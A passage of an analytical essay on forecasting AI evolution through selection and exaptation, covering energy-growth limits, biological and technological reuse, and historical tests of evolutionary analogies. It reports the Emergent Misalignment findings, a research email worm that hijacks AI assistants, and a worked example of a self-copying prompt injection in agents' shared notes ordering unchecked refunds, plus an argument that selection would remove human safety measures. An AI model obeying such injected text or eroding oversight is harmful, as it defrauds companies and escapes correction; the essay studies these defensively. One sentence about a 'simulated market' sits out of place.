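*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* also cites a trend in energy use to support the claim that extinction would take at most hundreds of years. Ellen says the energy that technology uses has followed an exponential curve fairly closely for about 1,000 years. If the curve continues, in less than 400 years waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead.

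Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* makes a milder version of this claim. The world now uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power. If that grows tenfold per century, or 2.33 per cent a year, the Earth's surface will reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years, according to the article.

We can check both claims, because a planet warms until it radiates as much heat as it receives. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. If technology adds q watts per square metre, the surface temperature in kelvin is roughly

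T = 1.13 × ((238 + q)/σ)^(1/4),

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, the constant that relates temperature to radiation. The factor of 1.13 represents the greenhouse effect at its present strength. Today q is only about 0.04. For the surface to reach 100 °C, q has to rise to about 440, and for it to melt lead, at 327 °C, q has to rise to about 4,300. The time this takes depends on the growth rate:

| Growth in energy use per year | Years until the surface reaches 100 °C | Years until it melts lead |
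|---|---|---|
| 1% | 940 | 1,170 |
| 2% | 470 | 590 |
| 2.33% | 400 | 500 |
| 3% | 320 | 390 |

Energy Central's arithmetic is correct. Ellen's figure requires growth of almost 3 per cent a year, at least in this simple model. A hotter atmosphere would hold more water vapour, which traps heat, so the real dates could be considerably earlier at any given growth rate.

The weak part of the argument is the growth trend. If energy use had grown by 3 per cent a year for the past 1,000 years, the whole world would have used about 3 watts at the start. At 2.33 per cent, it would have used 2,000 watts, about enough for an electric kettle. As a rough guess, 300 million people might have used 500 watts each in firewood and animal power. Average growth since then would be about 0.5 per cent a year, and at that rate Earth's surface would take more than 2,300 years to get hot enough to melt lead. The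 fast growth is recent, so a thousand-year record can't justify extending it for another 400 years.

The calculation does show that energy use on Earth can't grow at 2 or 3 per cent a year indefinitely. This limit applies to any civilisation, with or without AI, so it isn't evidence of how fast selection works. The calculation also fits badly with substrate-needs convergence, because a surface hot enough to melt lead would melt the solder in ordinary electronics, and selection for the conditions that hardware needs should work against such heat.

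### Data for a real estimate

Yudkowsky ends *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* by listing conditions that must hold through many generations before selection can build complex adaptations. These include substantial variation in reproduction, a lasting link between that variation and the individuals' characteristics, accurate heredity and frequent births. Estimating the rate of change requires numbers for these conditions and for transfer, correction and physical limits.

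| Quantity | Effect on the speed | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parts or copies replaced each year | Sets the length of a generation | Maintenance and deployment records |
| Advantage of the harmful variant | Doubling it halves the time to spread | Number of successors, compared across owners and years |
| How often the advantage reverses | Slows the change or stops it | The same comparison under different conditions |
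| Resemblance over many generations | Limits how much change can accumulate | Tests of behaviour along a whole line of descent |
| Copying between lineages | Adds to the rate of spread | Records of where code and prompts came from |
| Share of harmful variants that checks remove | Can cancel the advantage | Faults that testers plant on purpose |
| Materials and energy needed to alter the surroundings | Sets a minimum time for physical change | Construction and mining rates |

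Researchers could already collect most of these figures for agent prompts or open-weight models. For a fully autonomous AI they would have to guess, and modest differences between guesses greatly change the predicted speed. In a population of 100,000, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage and one-week generations takes over in about four and a half years. With a 0.1 per cent advantage and five-year generations, it takes about 115,000 years.

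## Finding which existing functions can be put to new uses

Selection builds complex features slowly, but a population can skip most of that work if an existing feature can do a new job. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen objects that calculations like Yudkowsky's leave this out. Code that has passed from system to system has already worked in many settings, so a random change will probably damage it, and putting it to another use is more efficient. Forecasters easily miss such changes because a component's history and stated purpose may not indicate its next use.

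### Adaptation and exaptation

Biologists have used "adaptation" to mean either a feature that natural selection built for its present use or any feature that is useful now, whatever its origin. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, proposed restricting the word to the first meaning. An exaptation is a useful feature that arose for some other use, or for none, and took on its present role later.

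Gould and Vrba's main example is feathers. In the scenario they discuss, the small running ancestors of birds had feathers that kept them warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and these feathered arms later made flight possible. The basic design of the feather is therefore an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for flight. Once birds could fly a little, selection adapted their feathers, bones and muscles for better flight. Gould and Vrba call such refinements secondary adaptations.

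They wrote that a small, feathered, running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers came before flight. In 1996 palaeontologists in China described a similar animal, *Sinosauropteryx*, a relative of birds with a coat of simple filaments.

A feature can also start as a by-product with no use. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas sniff each other's genitals when they meet. The biologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the female's genitals had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggest instead that selection favoured large, dominant females with high levels of male hormones, and that the hormones changed the genitals as a side effect. In the simulated market, accuracy changed along with token use in a similar way. In later experiments, blocking the hormones before birth didn't prevent the unusual genitals, which complicates Gould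 and Vrba's explanation. But they offered it as a possibility, to show that Kruuk couldn't infer the origin of a feature from its present use.

Some biologists think the term "exaptation" is unnecessary. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* gives the example of penguins, whose wings are modified versions of wings once used for flight. Selection always modifies something older, so on this view a change of function is an ordinary part of adaptation. This is a reasonable complaint about vocabulary, and the border between exaptation and adaptation is certainly blurred. Forecasters still need the distinction to estimate timing, because something can begin serving a new use at once, but refining it for that use takes many generations or a lot of engineering.

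### How a feature gets a new use

The magnetron, a tube that produces microwaves, shows the usual order of events:

1. **A feature has effects that nobody uses.** Engineers developed magnetrons for radar during the Second World War. The microwaves also heated anything nearby that contained water.
2. **The surroundings or the connections change.** The war ended, and the American manufacturer Raytheon had the skill to make magnetrons but far fewer military orders. In other cases a component gets a new neighbour. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen notes that a part can take on a new function just by connecting to other parts in a new way.
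3. **One of the effects begins to matter.** By the usual account, the Raytheon engineer Percy Spencer noticed in 1945 that a chocolate bar in his pocket had melted near a working magnetron. The company saw that it could sell cookers.
4. **Selection or design improves the feature for the new use.** Raytheon's first microwave oven, in 1947, was about as tall as a person. A model that fitted on a kitchen counter and cost less than $500 followed twenty years later.

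Gould and Vrba add that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects". Engineers improved the magnetron during the war for radar, not cooking. Their aims and what the armed forces rewarded could therefore have helped us predict better radar, but not the microwave oven. To find a device's unused effects, we have to study what it does physically.

### How many uses a system has in reserve

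Examples like these show that exaptation happens, but not how common unused abilities are. *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems* (Barve and Wagner, 2013) measured how common they are in metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the substances a cell is made of.

Barve and Wagner described a metabolism as a list of the reactions it contains, drawn from more than 5,000 known reactions. They started with the list for the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and had a computer add and remove reactions at random. After each change, the computer calculated whether the metabolism could still make all 63 of the bacterium's essential building blocks with glucose as its only source of carbon, and rejected the change if it couldn't. After many changes, the metabolism could still live on glucose but was otherwise a random set of reactions.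 Barve and Wagner collected 500 such metabolisms and tested each on 49 other carbon sources that had played no part in the selection.

Of the 500 networks, 96 per cent could live on at least one of the other foods. The average was 4.86 extra foods, with a standard deviation of 2.83. The "up to 44" in the paper's abstract is a maximum. Barve and Wagner then repeated the procedure for each of the other foods. Networks selected for acetate could use 9.75 others on average, while those selected for adenosine could use only 0.27.

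Networks with more reactions had more unused abilities. Chemical similarity helped predict which ones, so a network that could live on one sugar was more likely to be able to live on a related sugar. The number of reaction steps between two foods was a much poorer predictor. Its correlation with the share of networks able to use the second food was only −0.42.

Researchers outside the project told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the study was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least in metabolism. The study has important limits, because the networks existed only in a computer and Barve and Wagner assumed that every food could get into the cell. They also counted potential exaptations, such as an ability to live on acetate, which makes no difference to a bacterium until it has to eat acetate.

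Metabolic networks can have hidden abilities even without spare reactions, though adding spare reactions can make these abilities more common. In *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, Hosseini and Wagner (2016) examined every possible network, rather than a sample, using only the 51 reactions at the centre of metabolism (about 2 × 10¹⁵ networks) and ten foods. They found 161 networks that could live on glucose but would fail if they lost any one reaction. Of these, 154 could also live on another food. For acetate, the figure was only 16 out of 76, but it rose to over 60 per cent when they added five reactions that the networks didn't need.

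Removing everything unnecessary from a system doesn't reliably remove its unused abilities. But some of these abilities are hardly surprising. For example, every metabolic network that can live on fructose can also live on glucose, a very similar sugar.

### Glass, drugs and graphics processors

Technology also has by-products that later became useful. Coal tar was a sticky waste from producing gas for street lamps until chemists made dyes and medicines from it. *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation* (Andriani and Kaminska, 2020) studies these inventions and argues that theories of technological change fail to account for innovations that come from what existing artefacts make possible.

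Gianmario Cattani studied a more deliberate case in two papers of 2005 and 2006, which Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing list among the works that brought exaptation into research on innovation. The American glassmaker Corning had known since the 1930s how to make fused silica, an extremely pure glass used in products such as telescope mirrors. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham calculated that glass fibres could carry telephone calls if they lost less than 20 decibels of light per kilometre, a loss that leaves 1 per cent of the light after a kilometre. The glass then available lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometre, so only 1 per cent of the light was left after 20 metres. Most laboratories tried to purify ordinary glass, but Corning started from fused silica and in 1970 made a fibre that lost about 17 decibels per kilometre. Corning had developed the material decades before anyone wanted it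 for telephones, but it still had to do a lot of design work, including finding a way to make the core of the fibre bend light more than its outer layer.

Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017), in *Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving*, found that about 42 per cent of the new functions of existing drugs were exaptive. They believe this is the first measurement of exaptation in any industry. Most of the radical innovations in their sample were exaptive, and nearly all of them were in markets very distant from the drug's original one.

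Sildenafil is a well-known example. Pfizer was testing it for chest pain when volunteers reported erections, and the company sold it as Viagra. It later also became a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs.

The 42 per cent is a share of the new uses that people found, so it doesn't measure how likely a given drug is to get one. Medicine is also an unusually favourable field, because doctors record side effects carefully and can often prescribe an approved drug for another disease. We expect people to overlook more latent uses in fields without such records. The finding about distant markets is more worrying for forecasters, who would naturally start by looking for uses that resemble the old one.

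Graphics processors, like the magnetron, were built for one use and later adapted to another. Companies designed them to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. In the early 2000s, researchers who wanted to use the chips for science had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. Nvidia removed that obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, a system for programming its chips directly. Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported that a graphics processor trained some large networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. From 2017, Nvidia added secondary adaptations in the form of circuits made specifically for the matrix multiplication that neural networks need.

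An analyst in 2005 could have predicted part of this by comparing the arithmetic the chip did efficiently with the arithmetic other fields needed. The size of the new market was much harder to predict because it depended on neural networks working well, which few people expected at the time.

### What fine-tuning reuses

Developers who want a model for a new task usually fine-tune an existing one. If fine-tuning mostly redirects mechanisms the base model already has, studying the base model could show in advance what its fine-tuned versions might do, but would miss any new mechanisms that fine-tuning builds.

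Some of the best evidence for redirection is a worrying side effect of fine-tuning reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, and the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave people. A second model, trained on the same flawed code but with requests that gave an innocent reason for it, showed no such change.

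In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one kind of content. One feature became much more active after the harmful fine-tuning. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. When the researchers artificially increased its activity, the original model gave misaligned answers, and when they reduced it, the fine-tuned model behaved better. A mechanism that had helped the model predict what villains say in a story now affected what the assistant itself said, which is a good match for exaptation. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to reverse the change.

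The evidence from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, is more mixed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that pushed a base model's activity towards particular kinds of reasoning step, using a reasoning model to set the timing. This closed as much as 91 per cent of the gap between the two models' performance on mathematics problems, without changing the base model's weights. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the reasoning model when to use abilities the base model already had, which is closer to practice than to gaining a new function.

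Ward and colleagues (2025) found a more exact parallel to exaptation. They identified a direction, a particular pattern of activity, in a small base model made by Meta. When they strengthened this pattern in a reasoning model that others had trained from the same base, the reasoning model backtracked, meaning it stopped and reconsidered its last step. Strengthening it in the base model didn't cause backtracking, so the pattern took on this role only after fine-tuning had connected it to something else. Someone who had studied only the base model could have found the pattern without guessing its later role.

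Whether a model appears to have an ability also depends on how many attempts the study allows. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time therefore has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn a reward. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. This suggests that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

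*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia researchers, reported a different result. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, models solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. These experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. They make it likely that brief fine-tuning mostly reuses abilities the model already has, but they leave open how much new ability long training can add.

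### Functions from outside

An AI system may be able to get a function it lacks from elsewhere. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues compare this with the horizontal transfer that lets bacteria borrow resistance genes, and with cancers, which can switch on developmental programs already present in the patient's genome. In their account, an AI system could similarly borrow modules of code or take on adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. It could then use the new functions as soon as they were added.

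According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Müller and colleagues think a language model could predict which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code for that function. Bacteria, by contrast, can't choose which genes they encounter. The code may already be on the internet, so the model could skip the intermediate steps in developing the function, each of which would otherwise have to be useful by itself.

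Developers already reuse functions in a modest way. *MergeRepair* (2026) merged adapters for code-writing models, each trained for a separate task, and tested the result on repairing faulty programs without further training. The merged models showed some ability to generalise to repair, and the choice of merging method made little difference. The researchers don't claim that the same would hold for all software tasks. Program repair is also close to the adapters' original tasks, so this is weak evidence that merging could give a model a quite unrelated ability.

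Biology suggests that borrowed parts may not fit easily. *Plug-and-play evolution of the Klebsiella pneumoniae capsule locus enables serotype exchange*, about a bacterium that can swap the genes for its outer coat, explains that newly acquired functions are thought to rarely succeed for long. The new genes may disturb the cell's regulation or metabolism, and whether they help depends on the other genes present. Software has an advantage because programmers design many modules with standard connections so that they will work in systems the programmers have never seen. But a module can connect properly and still fail, for example because the agent lacks permission to use it or fails to recognize when to use it.

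The prediction also mixes two causes. If an agent works out that it needs a function to survive and looks for it, planning explains the acquisition, and the forecaster needs evidence about the agent's goals. If agents pick up modules for various reasons, and those whose modules happen to help them persist leave more copies, selection explains it. Such selection can happen without any plan for survival, as with agents that restart themselves because users find that convenient.

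### The toxoplasma analogy

Ellen illustrates reuse with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that can complete its life cycle only in cats. An infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cat urine and may even approach it. A cat that eats the rat becomes the parasite's next host. The rat's senses and navigation still work, but they now help the parasite reach a cat. Ellen concludes that a tiny piece of code can take over the functions of a far more capable system.

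The host's superior intelligence doesn't protect it from the parasite, just as it doesn't protect it from the rabies virus. But a new variant inside an AI would lack the parasite's long history of selection. Even in rodents, the effect may be less precise than Ellen's account suggests. Boillat and colleagues (2020) found that infected mice were also less afraid of other predators, and that the change in behaviour went along with brain inflammation.

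The claims about people are weaker still. Ellen says that the parasite infects 30 per cent of the human population and that infected people have more accidents and lose social relationships. In a study in Prague, Flegr and colleagues (2002) found that the odds of infection were about 2.65 times as high among people who had been in traffic accidents as among other residents. This comparison can't show which came first, or whether something else, such as a taste for risk, led to both. Sugden and colleagues (2016) tested 837 New Zealanders who had been followed since birth, 28 per cent of them infected, and found little evidence of any link with personality, impulse control, mental illness or thinking ability. Cats hardly ever eat people, so changing human behaviour wouldn't help the parasite. Any such effect is probably a by-product of what selection favoured in rodents.

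Ellen points out a flaw in the analogy that does not depend on this evidence. A variant that reuses an AI's functions need not be a parasite. It might help other variants spread, and then removing it would not benefit the system. Ellen also says that, in evolutionary terms, the people would be the parasites, because they limit the AI's reproduction for their own benefit. Their safety measures would be like a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and selection would eliminate those measures.

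The admission strengthens the worry in one way, because a helpful variant is harder to notice than a harmful one. But the conclusion about safety measures doesn't follow. As long as people decide what to copy, a component that passes its safety checks may well do better than one that doesn't. Ellen's prediction could hold for a fully autonomous AI whose parts compete, but it would then depend on the disputed premises about competition and control, and the parasite example gives no further support for those.

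In a closer parallel from software, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) wrote a worm, an email whose text made an AI email assistant copy the same text into its replies, where it could infect the recipients' assistants. The assistant's ability to read and send mail worked as its designers intended. The researchers wrote the worm on purpose and tested it in a closed setting, so it shows that text can take over an agent's functions but not that selection would produce such text.

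### Whether anyone can list the uses in advance

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that no one can list all the new uses of a thing in advance. A screwdriver, for example, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Each use depends on what other objects are around and what someone is trying to do, so the list has no natural end and no order in which to go through it. Without a complete list of possible outcomes, we can't assign probabilities to them.

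Kauffman also tells a story about the first tractors. The engine they needed was so heavy that it broke every frame engineers mounted it on. Then somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the frame. The block had always been rigid, but nobody would have listed that as one of an engine's functions.

The obvious reply is that people do find new uses by systematic search. Pharmaceutical researchers test thousands of approved drugs against a disease that none of them was meant to treat. Barve and Wagner found the unused abilities of 25,000 networks, and Hosseini and Wagner covered every network in their set. Some reuse is even repeatable. *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* reports experiments with bacteria that had lost FleQ, a protein that controls the genes for swimming. Again and again, the bacteria evolved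 to use the same replacement, NtrC, which normally controls their response to nitrogen. After a few such results, a biologist could predict the next one. (The conditions made this easy, because the bacteria had little need of NtrC's old function. Where they do need it, the two jobs may conflict.)

Kauffman can answer that each of these searches began with a list someone had written. Barve and Wagner tested 50 foods, so they could only find out which of those a cell can eat. They also mention the crystallins, proteins that began as enzymes and now bend light in the lens of the eye. Testing what a cell can eat would not have revealed that an enzyme could help an animal see.

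Kauffman is right that a list of uses can never be shown to be complete, so a forecaster who claims to have considered every possibility is mistaken. This matters less when we are worried about a particular outcome, because we can start from that use and search through the components, as the drug researchers start from a disease. For example, engineers can work through which parts of a system could carry an instruction from one agent to another, because only a limited number of parts store or send text. They may still overlook an unusual route, but they don't have to imagine everything an agent's memory could be used for.

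### Searching one component for new uses

An analyst can turn the steps of exaptation into four questions about a component:

1. What does it do besides its intended function, including effects that seem harmless or useless?
2. What might it soon connect to, such as new tools, new readers or other companies' systems?
3. Which prices could change enough to make one of those effects worth having, or worth tolerating?
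4. Who would gain from the new use, and can they keep, copy or improve the component?

The fourth question separates a curiosity from a forecast. A magnetron that melts chocolate remains an oddity unless someone can sell ovens.

Suppose the company with the customer-service agents adds a file of shared notes. After each ticket, an agent can write down something that may help the others, such as which form a refund requires. Before answering a customer, each agent searches the file and reads the notes that seem relevant. The analyst's answers might look like this:

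| Question | Shared notes |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Notes outlast the prompt of the agent that wrote them; they can contain text from customers; one agent's note changes what others do |
| New connections | The program that rewrites prompts starts to read the notes; agents gain a tool that issues refunds |
| Changed prices | Cheaper storage lets the company keep notes for longer; cheaper tokens let agents read more of them |
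| Who would gain | The manager, if tickets close faster; a customer who wants an undeserved refund; any working habit that the notes recommend |

The notes could gain a new use as a second channel of heredity. If the manager drops the hasty prompts, notes that recommend closing tickets quickly will remain, and careful agents may read them and become hasty. The population would then return to careful work more slowly than we would predict from the manager's ranking of prompts.

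The notes could also carry an instruction that gets itself copied, like the email worm. Suppose a customer sends a message telling agents to approve refunds without checking and to include this instruction in every note they write. The company deletes notes after 30 days, and agents read each note 40 times on average before then. If 2 per cent of those readings lead an agent to write a new note with the same instruction, each such note produces an average of 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 others. The instruction dies out after about five notes in total (1/(1 − 0.8)).

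Now storage becomes cheaper, and the company keeps notes for 90 days. Agents read each note 120 times, so each produces 2.4 others. One note leads to about 190 in the sixth round of copying, at least until there are too many notes for the agents to read each one as often. The agents, the notes and the customer's message are the same as before, but an effect that was always there now matters because storage is cheaper.

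The analyst can estimate the 2 per cent without waiting for an attack by planting a harmless sentence in some notes, asking agents to repeat it, and counting how often they do. With 40 readings per note, copying stays under control if fewer than 2.5 per cent of readings produce a new copy. With 120 readings, the limit is about 0.8 per cent. A result of 2 per cent would mean that the company can safely keep its notes for 30 days, or even 37, but shouldn't keep them for 90 unless it also stops agents from copying instructions out of customers' messages. If the company adds the refund tool later, the limits stay the same, but each copy of the advice will cost the company much more money.

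## Testing evolutionary analogies against the history of technology

Forecasters have reason to trust an analogy with biology only when it correctly predicts something that a simpler account does not. Describing the past in biological terms is easy, because we can call any product that sold well "fit" and any that vanished "extinct". Suppose someone compares phones to species and forecasts that phones will get cheaper. Anyone with a list of past prices could make the same forecast by extending the trend. If the comparison also predicted which phones would get cheaper fastest, and later prices confirmed it, we would have learned something the list doesn't contain.

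### Why costs fall as production grows

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, or Wright's law, and have found it in many industries. If y is the number of items made so far and c is the cost of the latest one,

c ∝ y^(−α).

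Each doubling of y, the number of items produced, multiplies the cost per item by 2^(−α). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical value for this factor, so the 200th item typically costs 80 per cent as much as the 100th.

The formula describes the pattern without explaining it. McNerney and colleagues derived it from blind trial and error. They treat a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. A component can be a part or a step in production, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Changing one component also changes the cost of others, as when a heavier engine needs a stronger frame. The model repeats four steps:

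1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components whose costs depend on it. Counting the chosen one, there are d of them.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of the d components.
4. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower than before. Otherwise keep the old ones.

In the simplest case, the product has one component, and each new version is equally likely to have any cost between 0 and 1. If the present cost is c, a new version is cheaper with probability c and then saves c/2 on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c²/2. As the cost falls, improvements become rarer and smaller. After t attempts, the average cost is 1/(1 + t).

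Links between components slow this down. With d linked components, the new costs have to add up to less than the old total C, and when C is small, the probability of this is C^d/d!. If three linked components cost 0.3 in total, a random change beats that about once in 222 attempts. Once the total has fallen to 0.15, it takes about 1,778 attempts. The average saving is also proportional to C, so

dC/dt ∝ −C^(d+1), which gives C ∝ t^(−1/d).

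McNerney and colleagues add a parameter γ that measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. It equals 1 in the case above and is higher when cheap versions are rarer. In general, α = 1/(γd).

If every item produced brings one attempt at improvement, this is Wright's law. With γ = 1 and d = 3, each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, a fall of 21 per cent. If the 100th item costs $100, the 200th costs $79, the 400th $63 and the 800th $50. If engineers simplify the design at the 100th item so that each component affects only one other (d = 2), the cost falls by 29 per cent per doubling instead, and the 800th item costs about $35.

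The model therefore predicts more than the shape of the curve, and its further predictions can't be derived from a line fitted to past costs. In the long run, the rate of improvement depends on the number of links per component, not the number of components. If some components have more links than others, the ones that are hardest to improve become bottlenecks. Costs fall steadily when several components are equally slow to improve, but in rare, large drops when one is much slower than the rest, because further progress then depends on a lucky change to that component.

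In 2017, Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee tested the prediction about links in 27 fields of technology. In each field's patents, they counted six keywords that indicate interactions between components, then compared the counts with how fast the field had improved. Fields with fewer of these keywords tended to have improved faster, and the correlation between improvement and the inverse of the count was 0.56. This accounts for less than a third of the variation (0.56² = 0.31), and counting keywords is a crude way to measure links. Still, the data supported a prediction that could easily have failed.

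McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than the model's random search, and that engineers often change the links themselves, which the model leaves out. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that neither this model nor its predecessors include the exchange between science and technology. The model also contains only one design, with no rivals, so its success is evidence that technology can improve through trial and error when people keep what works, but not that competition between products drives the improvement.

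### Polynesian canoes

The French philosopher Alain applied Darwin's reasoning to boats in 1908. He argued that nobody copies a badly made boat because it sinks after a voyage or two, and concluded that the sea shapes boats by destroying the bad ones. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, looked for evidence of such selection in the canoes of Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups.

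They used a survey from the 1930s to record which of 134 traits each island group's canoes had. They classed 96 traits as functional, such as the way builders attached the outrigger (a float beside the hull that prevents capsizing), and the other 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads. They calculated the distance between each pair of island groups by dividing the number of traits that only one group had by the number that either had. If two groups share 15 traits and 10 more occur in only one of them, the distance is 10/25, or 0.4.

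The distances were smaller for functional traits than for symbolic ones. To test whether this could be chance, Rogers and Ehrlich shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" 10,000 times, and only 56 shuffles gave a difference at least as large. They concluded that functional traits had changed more slowly, probably because most changes to a working canoe make it worse. Genes that matter most for survival also tend to change slowly, for the same reason.

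Rogers and Ehrlich's prediction was less risky than it looks, because their theory would have been supported whether functional traits changed faster or slower. Selection speeds up change when new designs are better and slows it down when they are worse, so they predicted only that the rate would differ.

A simpler explanation is that builders kept what they could see worked. In *Canoes and cultural evolution*, the archaeologist Shennan points out that we can't tell from the data whether crews drowned in bad canoes or builders copied good ones. He suggests that we might be able to tell from the timing, because copying could be far faster. That difference would matter a great deal in forecasting how long a design change will take.

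In *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, Beheim and Bell (2011) object that many random or directional processes could produce the difference in rates. They merged or dropped traits that made little practical sense, leaving 65, and compared 27 statistical models of which island groups had which traits. The four best models all combined the order in which people settled the islands with the local environment, and together they received 99 per cent of the statistical weight.

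New Zealand's settlers came from islands with narrow trees, where canoes needed an outrigger or a second hull for stability. New Zealand's trees were large enough to make wide, stable hulls, and outriggers and second hulls eventually disappeared there. The settlers' ancestry alone would not have predicted this change. But ancestry alone best explained the paddles, and none of the models explained the decorations well. An evolutionary forecast therefore has to treat different traits of the same object separately.

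### A wheel that improved in the hands of students

Selection can in principle improve a design that nobody understands. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show this happening among people. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by adjusting the position of a weight on each of its four spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts after seeing the previous student's last two settings and speeds.

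The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains had closed around 70 per cent of the gap between the first students' speed and the maximum. After the attempts, each student answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster. The average score didn't improve, going from 4.6 at the start of the chains to 4.5 at the end.

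In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory, but the wheel improved no faster. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to its centre and where its centre of mass is at the start. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse.

Other researchers have challenged the finding about understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a replication in Lyon. The researchers noticed that every question offered the answer "no difference", which was always wrong, and thought this might have misled many students. When they removed the option and used a longer test, understanding rose along with speed.

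In a third version, with 90 participants in Gothenburg, the wheel again got faster. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) found no link between participants' test scores and the speed of their wheels. But participants who built faster wheels also wrote better theories, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

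Together, the three experiments support the modest claim that people can bring a design close to its best before they can explain it fully, but usually learn something on the way. They don't show that passing the wheel from person to person was necessary. A simpler explanation is that 25 attempts are better than five. Testing it would require comparing the groups with individuals who made all 25 attempts themselves.

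A steady improvement does not show that selection caused it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the hypothetical example of songs that become simpler with each generation of singers. Simple songs may be spreading at the expense of complicated ones (selection, in the terms of the Price equation), or each singer may be simplifying every song while learning it (transmission). Biologists can usually assume selection when an animal's body comes to suit its surroundings, because they know of no other plausible cause, but changes in human culture do have other plausible causes.

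### Cornets and family trees

Biologists reconstruct family trees by comparing the traits of living species. Horizontal transfer can mislead this method, and it is common in technology.

In 2007, the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge and the biologist Ilya Tëmkin tested the method biologists use to infer evolutionary trees on cornets, brass instruments that Paris makers developed around 1830 by adding valves to the post horn. Patents, catalogues and dated instruments record much of the cornet's history, so they could check the computer's trees against it. The trees fitted badly because makers had copied successful features from one another and had sometimes revived features that others had abandoned decades before. If two makers use the same valve because one copied the other, the software treats the valve as a sign of common ancestry.

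The canoes present the same problem, according to *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, because neither their structure nor their decoration fits a genealogical pattern. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009) acknowledge in *Inferring population histories using cultural data* that we can reconstruct a people's history from its culture only if the people were isolated enough to pass on a core of traditions.

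Trees can work where that condition holds. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes a study that used a family tree of Pacific languages to infer how political systems had changed. The study indicated that societies became more complex in small steps but could lose complexity in larger drops. It also implied that the earliest society had only local communities, and archaeologists have found only small settlements from that time. A tree of technologies needs the same kind of independent check. Without one, a forecaster shouldn't assume that two similar products share an origin, or that a discarded feature is gone for good. Unlike a living species, which can't get genes from an extinct one, an engineer can copy an abandoned design from an old catalogue.

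### Combining parts and taking leaps

Darwin's theory explains complex organs as the result of many small changes, each useful. The economist W. Brian Arthur thinks this explanation is a poor guide to major inventions. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he argues that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. No series of small improvements to a piston engine leads to a jet engine. The jet engine's inventors combined compressors, combustion chambers and turbines already used in other machines.

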